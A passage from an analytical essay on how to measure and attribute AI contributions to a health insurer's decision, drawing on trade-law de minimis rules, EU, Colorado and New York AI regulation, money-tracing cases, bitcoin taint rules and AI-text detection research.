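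### A share of the work is not a share of the influence

No measure of value in the table depends on the error that started the case, which was the AI summary's omission of the fall. The summary is worth 40 euros because a person would have charged that much to write one, and it would be worth the same if it had mentioned the fall. The prediction is worth 50 euros whether it is 14 days or 40. AI's share of the work would therefore still be 50% if every AI output had been correct and the patient had recovered fully.

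Influence depends on what an output contains and on what people do with it. Suppose the physician spends an hour on the assessment but faces discipline for departing from the prediction, much as staff reportedly did in the UnitedHealth dispute. The hour adds to the human share of the work, but the physician has no real choice over the result. In another office, a physician might glance at the prediction, see that it makes no sense for the patient, and overrule it in a minute. That physician would determine the result even though the human share of the work was small. Measuring influence requires asking what would have happened with a different input, which takes other methods.

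Value shares can give some indication of how much opportunity people had to catch mistakes when the figures cover many cases. If the human share of an insurer's work fell from 50% to 5% within a year, a regulator would have good reason to ask whether anyone was still checking the files. NAFTA let carmakers average their calculations over a year and a model line, and an insurer could report an annual average in the same way. That average could show that people were checking less, but it could not be used to determine who should pay when a particular patient is injured.

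### What absorption is good for

Absorption is still useful in another way, because it removes the need to re-examine all the earlier steps at each new one. The National Law Review expects the panel's ruling, if the United States follows it, to save automotive suppliers from doing several calculations for the same core parts. Under a tracing rule, every firm between the border and the finished car has to pass on information about a small foreign part. Suppliers may not have that information, or may not want to reveal their costs to customers.

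Offices have the same problem. An insurer that receives a discharge summary from a hospital usually cannot tell how much of it AI wrote, and the hospital may not know either if it copied text from another provider. A rule requiring a full count would make the insurer investigate other organisations' software before deciding a routine claim. Absorption would let the insurer rely on the hospital's statement that the document had passed a test.

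This is reasonable only if the test covers what later readers need. A summary with at most 40% AI work can still omit a fall, so the physician learns nothing useful from knowing that it qualified. A better condition for absorption would be that the nurse had compared the summary with the original file and recorded the check. The physician could then rely on the summary without repeating the comparison. This comparison would take the nurse longer than checking the summary alone, which would use up some of the time AI saved, but one person would do it once instead of everyone repeating it at each step.

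Even then, absorption should apply only to routine processing. After an injury, an investigator who still treated the summary as settled would have no reason to open the original file, the only place where the fall is recorded.

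## Thresholds below which an AI contribution is ignored

Counting AI's share of a decision also requires a rule about what is too small to count. Few patients would want an insurer to tell them that software had corrected the spelling in a letter, and anyone who got such a notice with every letter would soon stop reading the notices. Trade law has de minimis thresholds, levels below which officials disregard a contribution, and several AI laws now contain similar tests. Under most of these tests, the AI summary in the worked case would not count, even though that is where the record of the fall was lost.

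### Small amounts in trade law

In a trade agreement, a de minimis rule lets a product qualify for lower duties when a minor part would otherwise disqualify it. Many goods qualify under what the Congressional Research Service calls a tariff-shift rule, which requires the finished product to have a different customs classification from its foreign materials. A $200 pump with a $15 foreign part that breaks this rule would normally lose the lower duty, but Article 4.12 of the US-Mexico-Canada agreement allows such parts up to 10% of the product's price, so the pump still qualifies. NAFTA allowed 7%, and the revised origin rules that the EU shares with its neighbours generally allow 15%. The $15 part still counts as foreign under any separate rule on value share.

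Under US export controls, a machine made in another country generally stays outside the licensing rules if controlled American components make up no more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for destinations such as Iran and North Korea, and for some military and other sensitive items any amount counts. The same American content can therefore be ignored in one sale but trigger the rules in another, depending on what the buyer might do with it.

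The best-known de minimis rule, the duty exemption for cheap parcels, depends on the value of the goods, not on what a product contains. It let one person import up to $800 of goods a day into the United States without duty, because collecting small sums can cost more than it brings in. US customs officers counted about 1.36 billion such parcels in fiscal year 2024. The government suspended the exemption for all countries in August 2025, and Congress has voted to repeal it from July 2027.

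Import rules on forced labour set no minimum threshold. Under a US law of 2021, customs officers presume that goods made "wholly or in part" in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and they bar the goods unless the importer can prove otherwise. They can stop a shirt that contains only 1% Xinjiang cotton. The EU's ban, which applies from December 2027, also covers goods made only partly with forced labour. The aim is to keep buyers from paying for any forced labour, and a threshold would permit a steady trade in small amounts.

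The trade rules that do tolerate small amounts add them up, so firms gain nothing by using more and smaller parts. The trade agreement applies its 10% limit to the combined value of all the offending parts, and export control adds together all the controlled content. The parcel exemption did not apply when a seller had split a single order into several shipments to stay under the limit.

### Decisions made "solely" by software

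Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Read literally, "solely" sets the highest possible threshold, because the article would not cover a process that is 99% automated. It would clearly not cover the insurer's decision, since three people worked on it.

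The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the word less favorably to companies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors behind it secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection if SCHUFA was right. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

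The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the judges' observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage in which the judges worried that, if a score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else.

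The ruling's test is how much the result depended on the software, rather than whether a person took part. If the insurer's physicians adopt the predicted number of days in almost every case, the prediction of 14 days could count as a decision. This is not certain, because the judges were considering a situation with three parties, whereas the insurer runs its prediction tool itself. Missing explanations are less of a concern here because the insurer holds all the information, but the concern about circumvention is just as strong.

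The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will negotiate next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing wording still applies.

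UK law still uses the word "solely" but now defines it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. A supervisor's signature would probably not count as meaningful involvement if the supervisor hadn't read the decision. The act also made it easier to take most solely automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and have a human review them. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health records, so they would apply to the insurer if its reviewers had no meaningful involvement.

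### Tests of material influence

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work or prepares material for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The firm that makes the system judges for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons.

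These rules are not yet in force. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is also doubtful whether the insurer's decision is on the list, which mentions risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not the payment of claims.

The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI output has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 to certain systems that were already on the market. It has an exception for AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing". That exception makes sense in a rule meant to tell readers where a text or image came from. It would make much less sense as a test of influence, because deleting one word from a medical assessment can reverse its conclusion.

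Another threshold applies to firms that modify someone else's general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that such a firm takes on a developer's duties for its changes if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The figure is indicative, and few firms come near it. If training the original took 10^25 operations, a software company could use 10^20, a hundred-thousandth as much, to make the model write shorter summaries. That might be enough to make the summaries leave out falls. The Commission presumably chose computing power because it is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

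Colorado has come closest to borrowing the trade term. In May 2026 its governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 act covered AI output that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome.

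The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers output that "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a job, a loan, insurance or health care. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", and it must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or constraining the choice. The first condition sounds easier to meet than the earlier "substantial" standard, but the second may well be harder, because it is no longer enough that the output could have changed the result. The act's examples of affecting the outcome are still broad enough to include most scores and rankings.

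The Colorado act gives no percentage, but it excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" and tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The state's attorney general may issue presumptions and examples to clarify what material influence means. Such guidance could be important because a test without numbers leaves each company to judge its own case, an approach New York City has already tried.

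### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city agency responsible for enforcement then defined this phrase in a rule, under which a tool is covered in only three situations:

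- The employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone.
- The employer combines that output with other criteria but gives it more weight than any of them.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached.

The definition depends on what the employer does with the tool, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them needs an audit. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that a company can properly consider itself not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders can't easily tell whether managers play that role, because there is usually no record of how much weight a manager gave a score.

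*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents in the first months after the law took effect in July 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have sent notices by email, and some may have decided that their tools did not count. The study calls this "null compliance" because researchers can measure how many employers complied but not how many failed to.

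Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This figure comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Most hiring tools may meet that standard, but the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with worse results had the most to gain from deciding that the law did not cover them.

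The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

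The gap between 1 and 17 is evidence of poor checking, but it doesn't show how many employers wrongly decided the law didn't cover them. All 32 companies had already published an audit and so had accepted that it did. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so it has little chance of learning about employers who wrongly consider themselves exempt.

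Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. This should help with defective audits, but it will help less with employers who say their managers gave the software's score slightly less weight than the interview.

### Fifteen small tools

Suppose the insurer replaces its three AI tools with 15 smaller ones, each doing work worth 10 euros. One extracts the diagnoses, for example, and another lists the drugs or puts the dates in order. The AI work is still worth 150 of the 300 euros, or half the total. But each tool accounts for only 3.3%, so a regulator who applied a 10% threshold to each one would ignore all 15 and find no AI contribution to the decision.

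Trade law would avoid this result by adding the 15 contributions together and comparing the total with the limit, but AI laws tend to examine one tool or one output at a time. Under New York's rule, at least as worded, an employer could avoid an audit by splitting the software's share of an assessment between tools. Suppose an interview counts for 34% of the assessment and two AI scores count for 33% each. Software then accounts for 66% of the assessment, but neither tool would need an audit because neither score outweighs every other criterion.

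Adding up the shares would still not measure the risk. If each of the 15 tools independently has a 1% chance of making a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. A threshold that ignored each tool because its own risk was only 1% would miss most of that combined risk.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if the tools run on the same underlying model. If the tools tend to fail on the same files, the chance of at least one error is lower, falling to 1% if they always fail together. But a patient with such a file would face several errors, and staff who compared the outputs would find that they agreed. Dividing the work could also make each tool more reliable. If the chance of an error fell to 0.2% per tool, the combined risk would be about 3%, the same as for three tools with a 1% chance each. Splitting the work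 is therefore not always dangerous, but applying a threshold to each tool separately doesn't show when it is.

### An omission has no size

A threshold needs a quantity to compare with the limit, and it is hard to find one for the fall missing from the summary. The omission added no words and cost nothing. One could instead count what the AI tool left out, but a summary is meant to leave things out. A tool that reduces a 200-page file to one page drops 99.5% of the pages whether or not the remaining page mentions the fall, so a good summary and a dangerous one would get the same score.

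The importance of an omission depends on what a reader would have done with the missing fact, so it can't be measured from the summary alone. Suppose a summary given to a physician leaves out a patient's fall. If the physician would have recommended a longer stay after reading about it, that missing line mattered more than everything in the summary. If the recommendation would have been the same, the omission made no difference to the decision.

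The legal tests have the same difficulty because they depend on whether someone relied on an output. The table applies their wording to the three AI contributions in the worked case, as if each law covered the insurer. New York's law actually covers only hiring and promotion, and the Colorado act largely exempts health insurers because federal health privacy law already regulates them.

| Test | Summary without the fall | Prediction of 14 days | Draft of the decision |
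|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Not covered | Covered if the physician draws strongly on it | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably exempt as preparation | Covered, since it profiles the patient | Probably exempt |
| Colorado | Excluded as a summary | Covered if it affected the outcome | Excluded as drafting |
| New York City | Not covered | Covered if it outweighs all other factors | Not covered |

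Every test covers the prediction, but none clearly covers the summary. Yet the prediction may have been reasonable for a patient with no recent fall.

A lawyer could argue that a summary tool makes a judgement whenever it leaves out a fact. One of Colorado's exclusions for summaries applies only if the system produces no "inference" that materially influences the decision, and omitting the patient's fall might count as such an inference. The argument is reasonable, but the patient's lawyer would first have to learn that the file recorded a fall, and the act's separate exclusion for tools that only summarise would still be an obstacle.

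Legislators left summaries out for an understandable reason. Offices routinely use AI to condense and draft text, so a law that required a notice for every such use would cover almost every decision, and people would learn very little from the notices. But human review does not make these tools harmless, because a reviewer can easily miss an omission.

### Share or stakes

A threshold could instead depend on expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. In the worked case, a 10-euro tool with a 1% chance of causing the 100,000-euro loss has an expected loss of 1,000 euros, a hundred times the value of its work. A spelling checker may also do 10 euros' worth of work, but if its chance of causing the same loss is one in a million, its expected loss is 10 cents. Both tools have a 3.3% share, so a threshold on share must treat them alike, while a threshold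 on expected loss could ignore only the spelling checker.

The weakness of this approach is that the estimates would have to come mostly from the companies that want an exemption. An insurer that wrote down 0.01% instead of 1% would reduce the expected loss from 1,000 euros to 10, and it might take years of injuries to prove the figure wrong. Legislators have mostly chosen a cruder method, which is to list the kinds of decision in which errors are serious, as the AI Act does with its high-risk uses and Colorado does with fields such as housing, insurance and health care. A list treats trivial and grave insurance decisions alike, but companies would find it hard to evade by splitting the work, because a decision to stop paying for care is still an insurance decision whether the insurer uses three AI tools or 15.

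Both laws cover a decision because of its stakes, but they then weaken the protection by also testing the influence of each system, which exempts the summary tool. For serious decisions, it would be better to count every tool that can change the content of the material, and to exempt only those that can't, such as storage software or a spelling checker that flags mistakes for a person to correct. The duties could still differ by tool. A prediction tool might need an audit and a notice to the patient, while a summary tool might need only the recorded comparison with the original file that would also justify absorption.

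This comparison would take more work than applying the present exemptions, perhaps much more where files are long. Nobody should have to do it to choose a conference room, but it seems worthwhile for a decision to end a patient's care, especially as the insurer could limit it to facts that commonly affect the length of a stay, such as falls and seizures.

The threshold for requiring notices should not also determine who pays for an injury. Before a decision, nobody knows which of thousands of small AI contributions will cause harm, so it is reasonable to ignore some of them. Once harm has occurred, an investigator may know which contribution caused it, and its small share of the work is no reason to excuse anyone. Tort law has its own rules for trivial causes. The Colorado General Assembly separated these questions by providing that compliance with the act is no defence under other laws.

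Under the same act, a person affected by a harmful decision that a covered tool materially influenced may ask for "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must not default to the system's output, and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. If the act applied to the insurer, the prediction would give the patient this right, and a reviewer who opened the original file could find the fall that the exempt summary tool left out. But the insurer would have 30 days after the decision to tell the patient about the right, and in the worked case the patient goes home on day 14.

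## Tracing AI content through mixed material

After an injury, an investigator may know that a case file contained AI output but not whether the decision relied on it. Lawyers have a similar difficulty when stolen money passes through a bank account that also holds legitimate money. They use tracing, which means following an input through later mixtures and exchanges. NAFTA's list of foreign car parts was a simple form of tracing, because each listed part stayed recognisable. Pounds in an account can't be told apart, so courts have had to adopt conventions about which ones left first.

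### Money in a bank account

The best-known convention is first in, first out, which comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816). Clayton was a customer of a London bank run as a partnership, and the partners were personally liable for its debts. When one of them, William Devaynes, died in 1809, the bank owed Clayton £1,717. Clayton kept paying money in and taking it out, and had withdrawn more than that sum by the time the bank failed. The Court of Chancery matched each withdrawal with the earliest deposit that the bank had not yet repaid, so it treated the £1,717 as repaid and held that Devaynes's estate owed Clayton nothing.

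First in, first out is a plausible guess about what a bank and its customer intend, but it is harder to defend when someone has paid another person's money into the account. In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), a solicitor sold bonds worth £2,145 that he held for a client and put the proceeds into his own account. The account held £3,000 when he died. Under first in, first out, he had already spent much of the client's money. The Court of Appeal presumed instead that a trustee who draws on a mixed account spends his own money first, so the client's money was still there.

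In *Re Oatway* (1903), a trustee mixed £3,000 of trust money with £4,000 of his own, bought shares for £2,137 and squandered the rest. Under the same presumption, that a trustee spends his own money first, the shares would have been his and the trust's money would have been lost. The High Court instead let the beneficiaries claim the proceeds of the shares. The courts in *Hallett* and *Oatway* assumed opposite orders of spending, but both resolved the uncertainty against the trustee who caused it.

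Courts limit what they will presume. In *James Roscoe (Bolton) Ltd v Winder* (1915), a man kept £455 that he should have handed over to a company. He spent his account down to £25, then paid in other money until it held £358. The company could trace only £25 because no more of its money could have remained when the balance was at its lowest, whichever money he is assumed to have spent first. Lawyers call this the lowest intermediate balance rule.

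Courts treat claimants more evenly when none of them did anything wrong. After the investment firm Barlow Clowes collapsed, the "first in, first out" rule would have left most of the remaining money to the latest investors. The English Court of Appeal held in 1991 that the rule is a default that does not apply when it would be impracticable or unjust, and the investors shared the money in proportion to their claims.

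American courts disagree about how to treat accounts that mix legal and illegal money, even under a single money-laundering statute, which applies to transactions of more than $10,000 in criminal proceeds. According to Spensley (2023), two federal appeals courts require prosecutors to trace the money to a specific crime, while most assume that a large enough payment from a mixed account falls under the law. As a middle course, Spensley proposes treating each payment as containing the same percentage of illegal money as the account.

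### Identical goods and stolen bitcoin

Firms use similar conventions for their stock. A factory that keeps identical local and foreign bolts in one bin cannot tell which went into a particular pump. North American origin rules let it assume that it used the oldest bolts first, the newest first, or an average mix, as long as it keeps to one method for the whole financial year. Otherwise it could pick whichever method suited each shipment. International accounting standards allow such conventions only for interchangeable goods, so a jeweller with ten different rings has to use the actual cost of each ring sold. The standards don't allow the newest-first method at all.

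Bitcoin transactions are public, but a transaction can combine several payments and then divide the total, which can mix stolen coins with others. Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, in *Making Bitcoin Legal*, compare rules for deciding which coins are "tainted", meaning linked to a crime. Suppose three stolen bitcoin and then seven good ones go into a transaction. Under the "poison" rule, all ten count as stolen. Under the "haircut" rule, each counts as 30% stolen. Under the "first in, first out" rule, the first three to come out count as stolen and the other seven as clean.

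The researchers prefer first in, first out, partly because it limits how far the taint spreads. In the follow-up paper *Bitcoin Redux*, Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) traced 46,653 bitcoin stolen in 2012 from customers of the hosting company Linode. The haircut rule tainted just over 93% of all addresses, while first in, first out tainted 1.35%. The earlier paper gave almost 5% and 0.67% for the same theft, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but in both papers the taint spread much less under first in, first out.

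A rule that taints fewer addresses is more convenient for the police and for honest owners, but not necessarily more accurate. As *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) explains, users can choose the order of a transaction, so a thief who knows the rule can steer the taint elsewhere. A better argument for first in, first out, made in *Tendrils of Crime* (2019), is that it loses no information, so an investigator can trace a coin back to its origins as well as follow stolen coins forward. An inquiry into a harmful decision also has to work backwards, since it starts with the harm.

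Anderson and colleagues make an exception for "laundries", services that mix coins to hide where they came from. Using one is a sign of bad faith, so they apply the poison rule. Someone who puts one black coin and nine white ones into a laundry should expect ten black ones back.

### Ten statements, of which the decision used five

Suppose a case file holds ten statements. The first three are AI output that nobody checked, and staff wrote the other seven. The decision relies on five of the ten, but nobody recorded which five. How much of the decision's basis is unchecked AI output?

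| Rule | Assumption | Unchecked AI output |
|---|---|---:|
| Any taint spoils the whole | One bad statement is enough | 100% |
| First in, first out | The decision used the first five | 60% |
| Pro rata | The five have the same mix as the file | 30% |
| Last in, first out | The decision used the last five | 0% |

Some of these answers are more plausible than others. There are 252 ways to choose five statements from ten. Of these, 21 include no AI statements, 105 include one, 105 include two, and 21 include all three. If every choice is equally likely, the average is 1.5 AI statements out of five, or 30%. The pro rata answer is therefore right on average, but it can't be right in any single case because a decision can't rely on one and a half statements. First in, first out and last in, first out give the highest and lowest possible shares, each of which has a probability of about 8%.

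The chance that the decision relied on at least one AI statement is about 92%. The rule that any taint spoils the whole would usually be right that some unchecked AI output was involved, though badly wrong about how much, and it looks like the crudest of the four rules.

People do not choose statements at random. A physician in a hurry may read the top of the file and stop, in which case first in, first out comes close to the truth. Researchers would have to study how physicians work to find out whether they do this, because it can't be inferred from a rule that a judge devised for a bank account in 1816.

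Better records would make a convention unnecessary. If each statement had carried a source label, and the decision had cited the five it relied on, an investigator could count how many of those came from AI. If one did, the AI share would be 20%, which none of the four rules gives.

### Keeping the sources apart

Certification schemes for goods such as timber and cocoa must decide how much mixing to allow in a product sold as certified. BSI (2020), the British standards body, ranks five "chain of custody" models by strength. The last column of the table applies each model to a case file.

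| Model | Goods | Case file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | One source, kept separate throughout | Each statement names the tool or person it came from |
| Segregated | Several certified sources, never mixed with uncertified goods | AI output and staff statements stay in separate sections |
| Controlled blending | A known, controlled proportion | Every file has three AI statements in ten |
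| Mass balance | Free mixing, with totals that must match over a period | The insurer reports 30% AI output for the year |
| Book and claim | Certificates that firms trade separately from the goods | The insurer buys credit for human work done elsewhere |

Mass balance is common where keeping materials apart is impractical, and ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) sets out detailed requirements for it. DIN, the German standards body, lists two methods. In the rolling average method, a firm claims the average certified percentage for its output. In the credit method, it can assign all the certified content to some products and none to others, even if every product contains the same mixture. An insurer whose 1,000 files each contained 30% AI output could use the credit method to assign all of that output to 300 files and declare the other 700 decisions entirely human.

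This makes some sense for plastic, because someone who pays extra for a recycled bottle wants to support recycling, and the money does so whichever bottle the recycled plastic ends up in. An annual total doesn't help a patient, who needs to know about one particular file. With segregation, the patient's lawyer could tell which statements came from AI. The lawyer would need identity preservation to find out which tool produced them, and would have to know that before looking for a fault in the tool. The UNTP, a United Nations specification for supply-chain records, also describes identity preservation as the strongest link between a product and a claim about it.

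### How statements differ from money

Anderson and colleagues illustrate interchangeable property with sheep. If ten of Marcus's sheep had wandered into Pliny's field in Roman times, a court would have let Marcus take back any ten. Sheep now have electronic tags, so he could recover his own.

Statements can be told apart, so there is a fact about whether a physician relied on "the patient lives alone" or "the patient can climb stairs," even if nobody wrote it down. There is no such fact about which pounds left a bank account, because the bank merely owes its customer a sum, and only a convention can settle the question. A convention about statements is a substitute for lost evidence, and it should give way as soon as an earlier draft or an email shows what happened. Similarly, US tax rules have since 2025 assumed first in, first out for cryptocurrency sales unless the owner identifies the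 specific units.

AI statements can also be copied, unlike coins. An accountant can check that three stolen coins went in and three came out, but a single AI statement can appear in the summary, the assessment and the letter, and still be in the file afterwards. Copying could make even a labelled file misleading, because a member of staff who read the second statement before writing the seventh may have repeated it in other words. The file would then contain four AI statements, although the labels show three.

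The lowest intermediate balance rule applies in part. Suppose a nurse deletes two of the three AI statements before the physician opens the file. At most one of the five statements can then be AI output, so the AI share cannot exceed 20%. A dated history of the file could therefore set an upper limit on that share even if nobody recorded which statements the decision used. But the limit holds only if the physician never saw the earlier version, because a deleted statement, unlike money that a trustee has spent, can remain in the physician's memory.

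The law also lets a shopper who receives a stolen £10 note as change, in good faith, keep it, because shopping would be impractical if everyone had to investigate every note. But a false statement produced by an AI tool remains just as unreliable after a physician accepts it in good faith, until someone compares it with the original file.

The most serious difference is that a statement can shape a decision that repeats none of its words. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) extracted outlines from 50 AI-generated stories and had people write new stories from them without seeing the originals. Pangram 4, a commercial detector that relies on wording, flagged 8% of the new stories as AI. The researchers' own detector, which relies on an outline of a text's ideas, flagged 68%. It still missed about a third of the stories, and a medical assessment has far fewer ideas to detect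 than a story. If a physician reads a prediction of 14 days and then argues for 14 days in their own words, the only trace left is a number that a person could easily have chosen too.

### Detecting AI text after people have edited it

If nobody labelled the statements, software can still identify the ones AI wrote fairly well, provided nobody has edited them since. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tested classifiers that used 14 simple measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary. The classifiers told AI-generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy for seven of the eight AI models tested, and about 79% for the eighth. The same measures were much less effective at telling human text that AI had edited from ordinary human text.

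*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, every word has a single author. If AI rewrites the person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's but the wording is the AI's, and it makes little sense to ask who wrote a particular word. The paper's detector therefore estimates how heavily AI has edited a text as a whole. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with about 90% accuracy. Even if it did as well on single statements, and its errors were independent, the chance of sorting all ten statements correctly would be only 0.9^10, or about 35%. The real chance is probably lower, since a one-sentence statement gives a detector very little text to analyze.

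In the insurer's process, people edit text that AI has written, which makes the AI content harder to detect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier research that human editing impairs detection more than switching to a different AI model does. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped significantly on mixed texts that people had edited.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, use a detector to score each word for AI editing on a scale from 0 to 1. When people edited AI-generated text, its overall score fell in 66.5% to 96.8% of cases, depending on the texts and the version of the detector. The score should fall, because the text has become partly human. But in a set of texts edited by professional writers, it fell by 0.11 even in passages they had left unchanged, compared with 0.31 in those they had changed. A nurse who rewrites two sentences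 of an AI summary could therefore make the unedited sentences look more human too. Bao and colleagues warn against using their detector as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares human-written academic texts before and after professional editing. The editing lowered one detector's false-alarm rate by 10.7 percentage points and raised another's by 5.8 points. An insurer could therefore pick the detector whose errors favored it, and an employee who had carefully polished a statement might struggle to prove they wrote it.

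Asking the staff may not settle the matter either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, to match their own style. By a computer measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing. Yet the participants thought the edited texts represented them just as well as their unaided writing did. The study measured style rather than content, and a nurse may remember correcting a drug dose more clearly than replacing an adjective. Still, a person's sincere estimate of how much of a text is their own seems to be weak evidence.

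The question in the ten-statement example concerns *unchecked* AI output, and even a perfect detector of AI text could not show which statements had been checked. A nurse who compares an AI statement with the original file and finds it correct will leave it as it is. The wording is then the same as if nobody had checked it, so only a record of the check can show the difference.

### Who bears the doubt when records are missing

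If nobody kept a record and software can't reconstruct one, someone has to bear the uncertainty. Under *Hallett* and *Oatway*, the person who mixed the money bears it. In a patient's claim against the insurer, the equivalent would be to presume that the decision relied on all three unchecked statements, or 60% of its basis, unless the insurer could show otherwise. First in, first out gives the same figure here only because of the order of the statements. If the AI statements had come last in the file, it would give 0%, while the presumption would still give 60%.

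The main argument for the presumption is that the insurer can easily label a statement when it enters the file, while the patient cannot. The presumption removes the advantage an insurer would gain from missing records under a pro rata rule. If the insurer knew its decision had relied on all three AI statements, having no records would still reduce the share from 60% to 30%.

The argument against this presumption is that Hallett had sold a client's bonds, whereas an insurer that uses a summary tool has stolen nothing and may have received the file already mixed from a hospital. Its position can be closer to that of the Barlow Clowes investors, who had done nothing wrong and shared the loss in proportion. The presumption therefore seems fair only if the insurer had a duty to track its sources or could easily have foreseen that a patient would need to know them. An insurer that deliberately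 removed the labels would be more like someone using a bitcoin laundry, and a court would have good reason to treat all ten statements as unchecked.

The presumption should also depend on who is making the claim. Suppose the insurer compensates the patient and then sues the developer of the AI tool. Presuming that all three AI statements went into the decision would let the insurer benefit from its own poor records at the expense of a firm that had no control over them. The court should instead presume that the decision used none of the three. The same gap in the records would then lead to a figure of 60% in one lawsuit and 0% in the other. These figures contradict each other as accounts of what happened, as do the orders of spending in *Hallett* and *Oatway*, but they are consistent as a rule about who has to prove what.

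The doubt should not count against the physician merely because they wrote the assessment. The insurer chose the software and decided what it would record, so presuming against the physician would penalise someone who could not have prevented the gap in the records.

The 60% should not set anyone's share of the compensation because, like a word count, it gives every statement equal weight. Tracing would also not help with the fall omitted from the summary in the worked case, since a rule can trace only sentences the summary contains.

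## Measuring causal contribution

Unlike tracing, causal measures can deal with omissions, because they compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The worked case doesn't specify what would otherwise have happened, so suppose that the physician would have recommended a longer stay after reading about the fall, and that the longer stay would have prevented the injury. Suppose also that either the nurse or the supervisor could have found the fall by comparing the summary with the original file, but neither did. On these assumptions, the injury happened only because the AI tool omitted the fall and both the nurse and the supervisor missed the omission.

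### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a contribution is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Let A, N and S equal 1 if the AI omission, the nurse's miss and the supervisor's miss occurred, and 0 if they did not. The outcome is A × N × S, which is 1 only if all three occurred. Changing any one of them to 0 prevents the harm, so all three are but-for causes. The test gives only a yes or a no for each contribution, so it doesn't show how to divide 100,000 euros among them.

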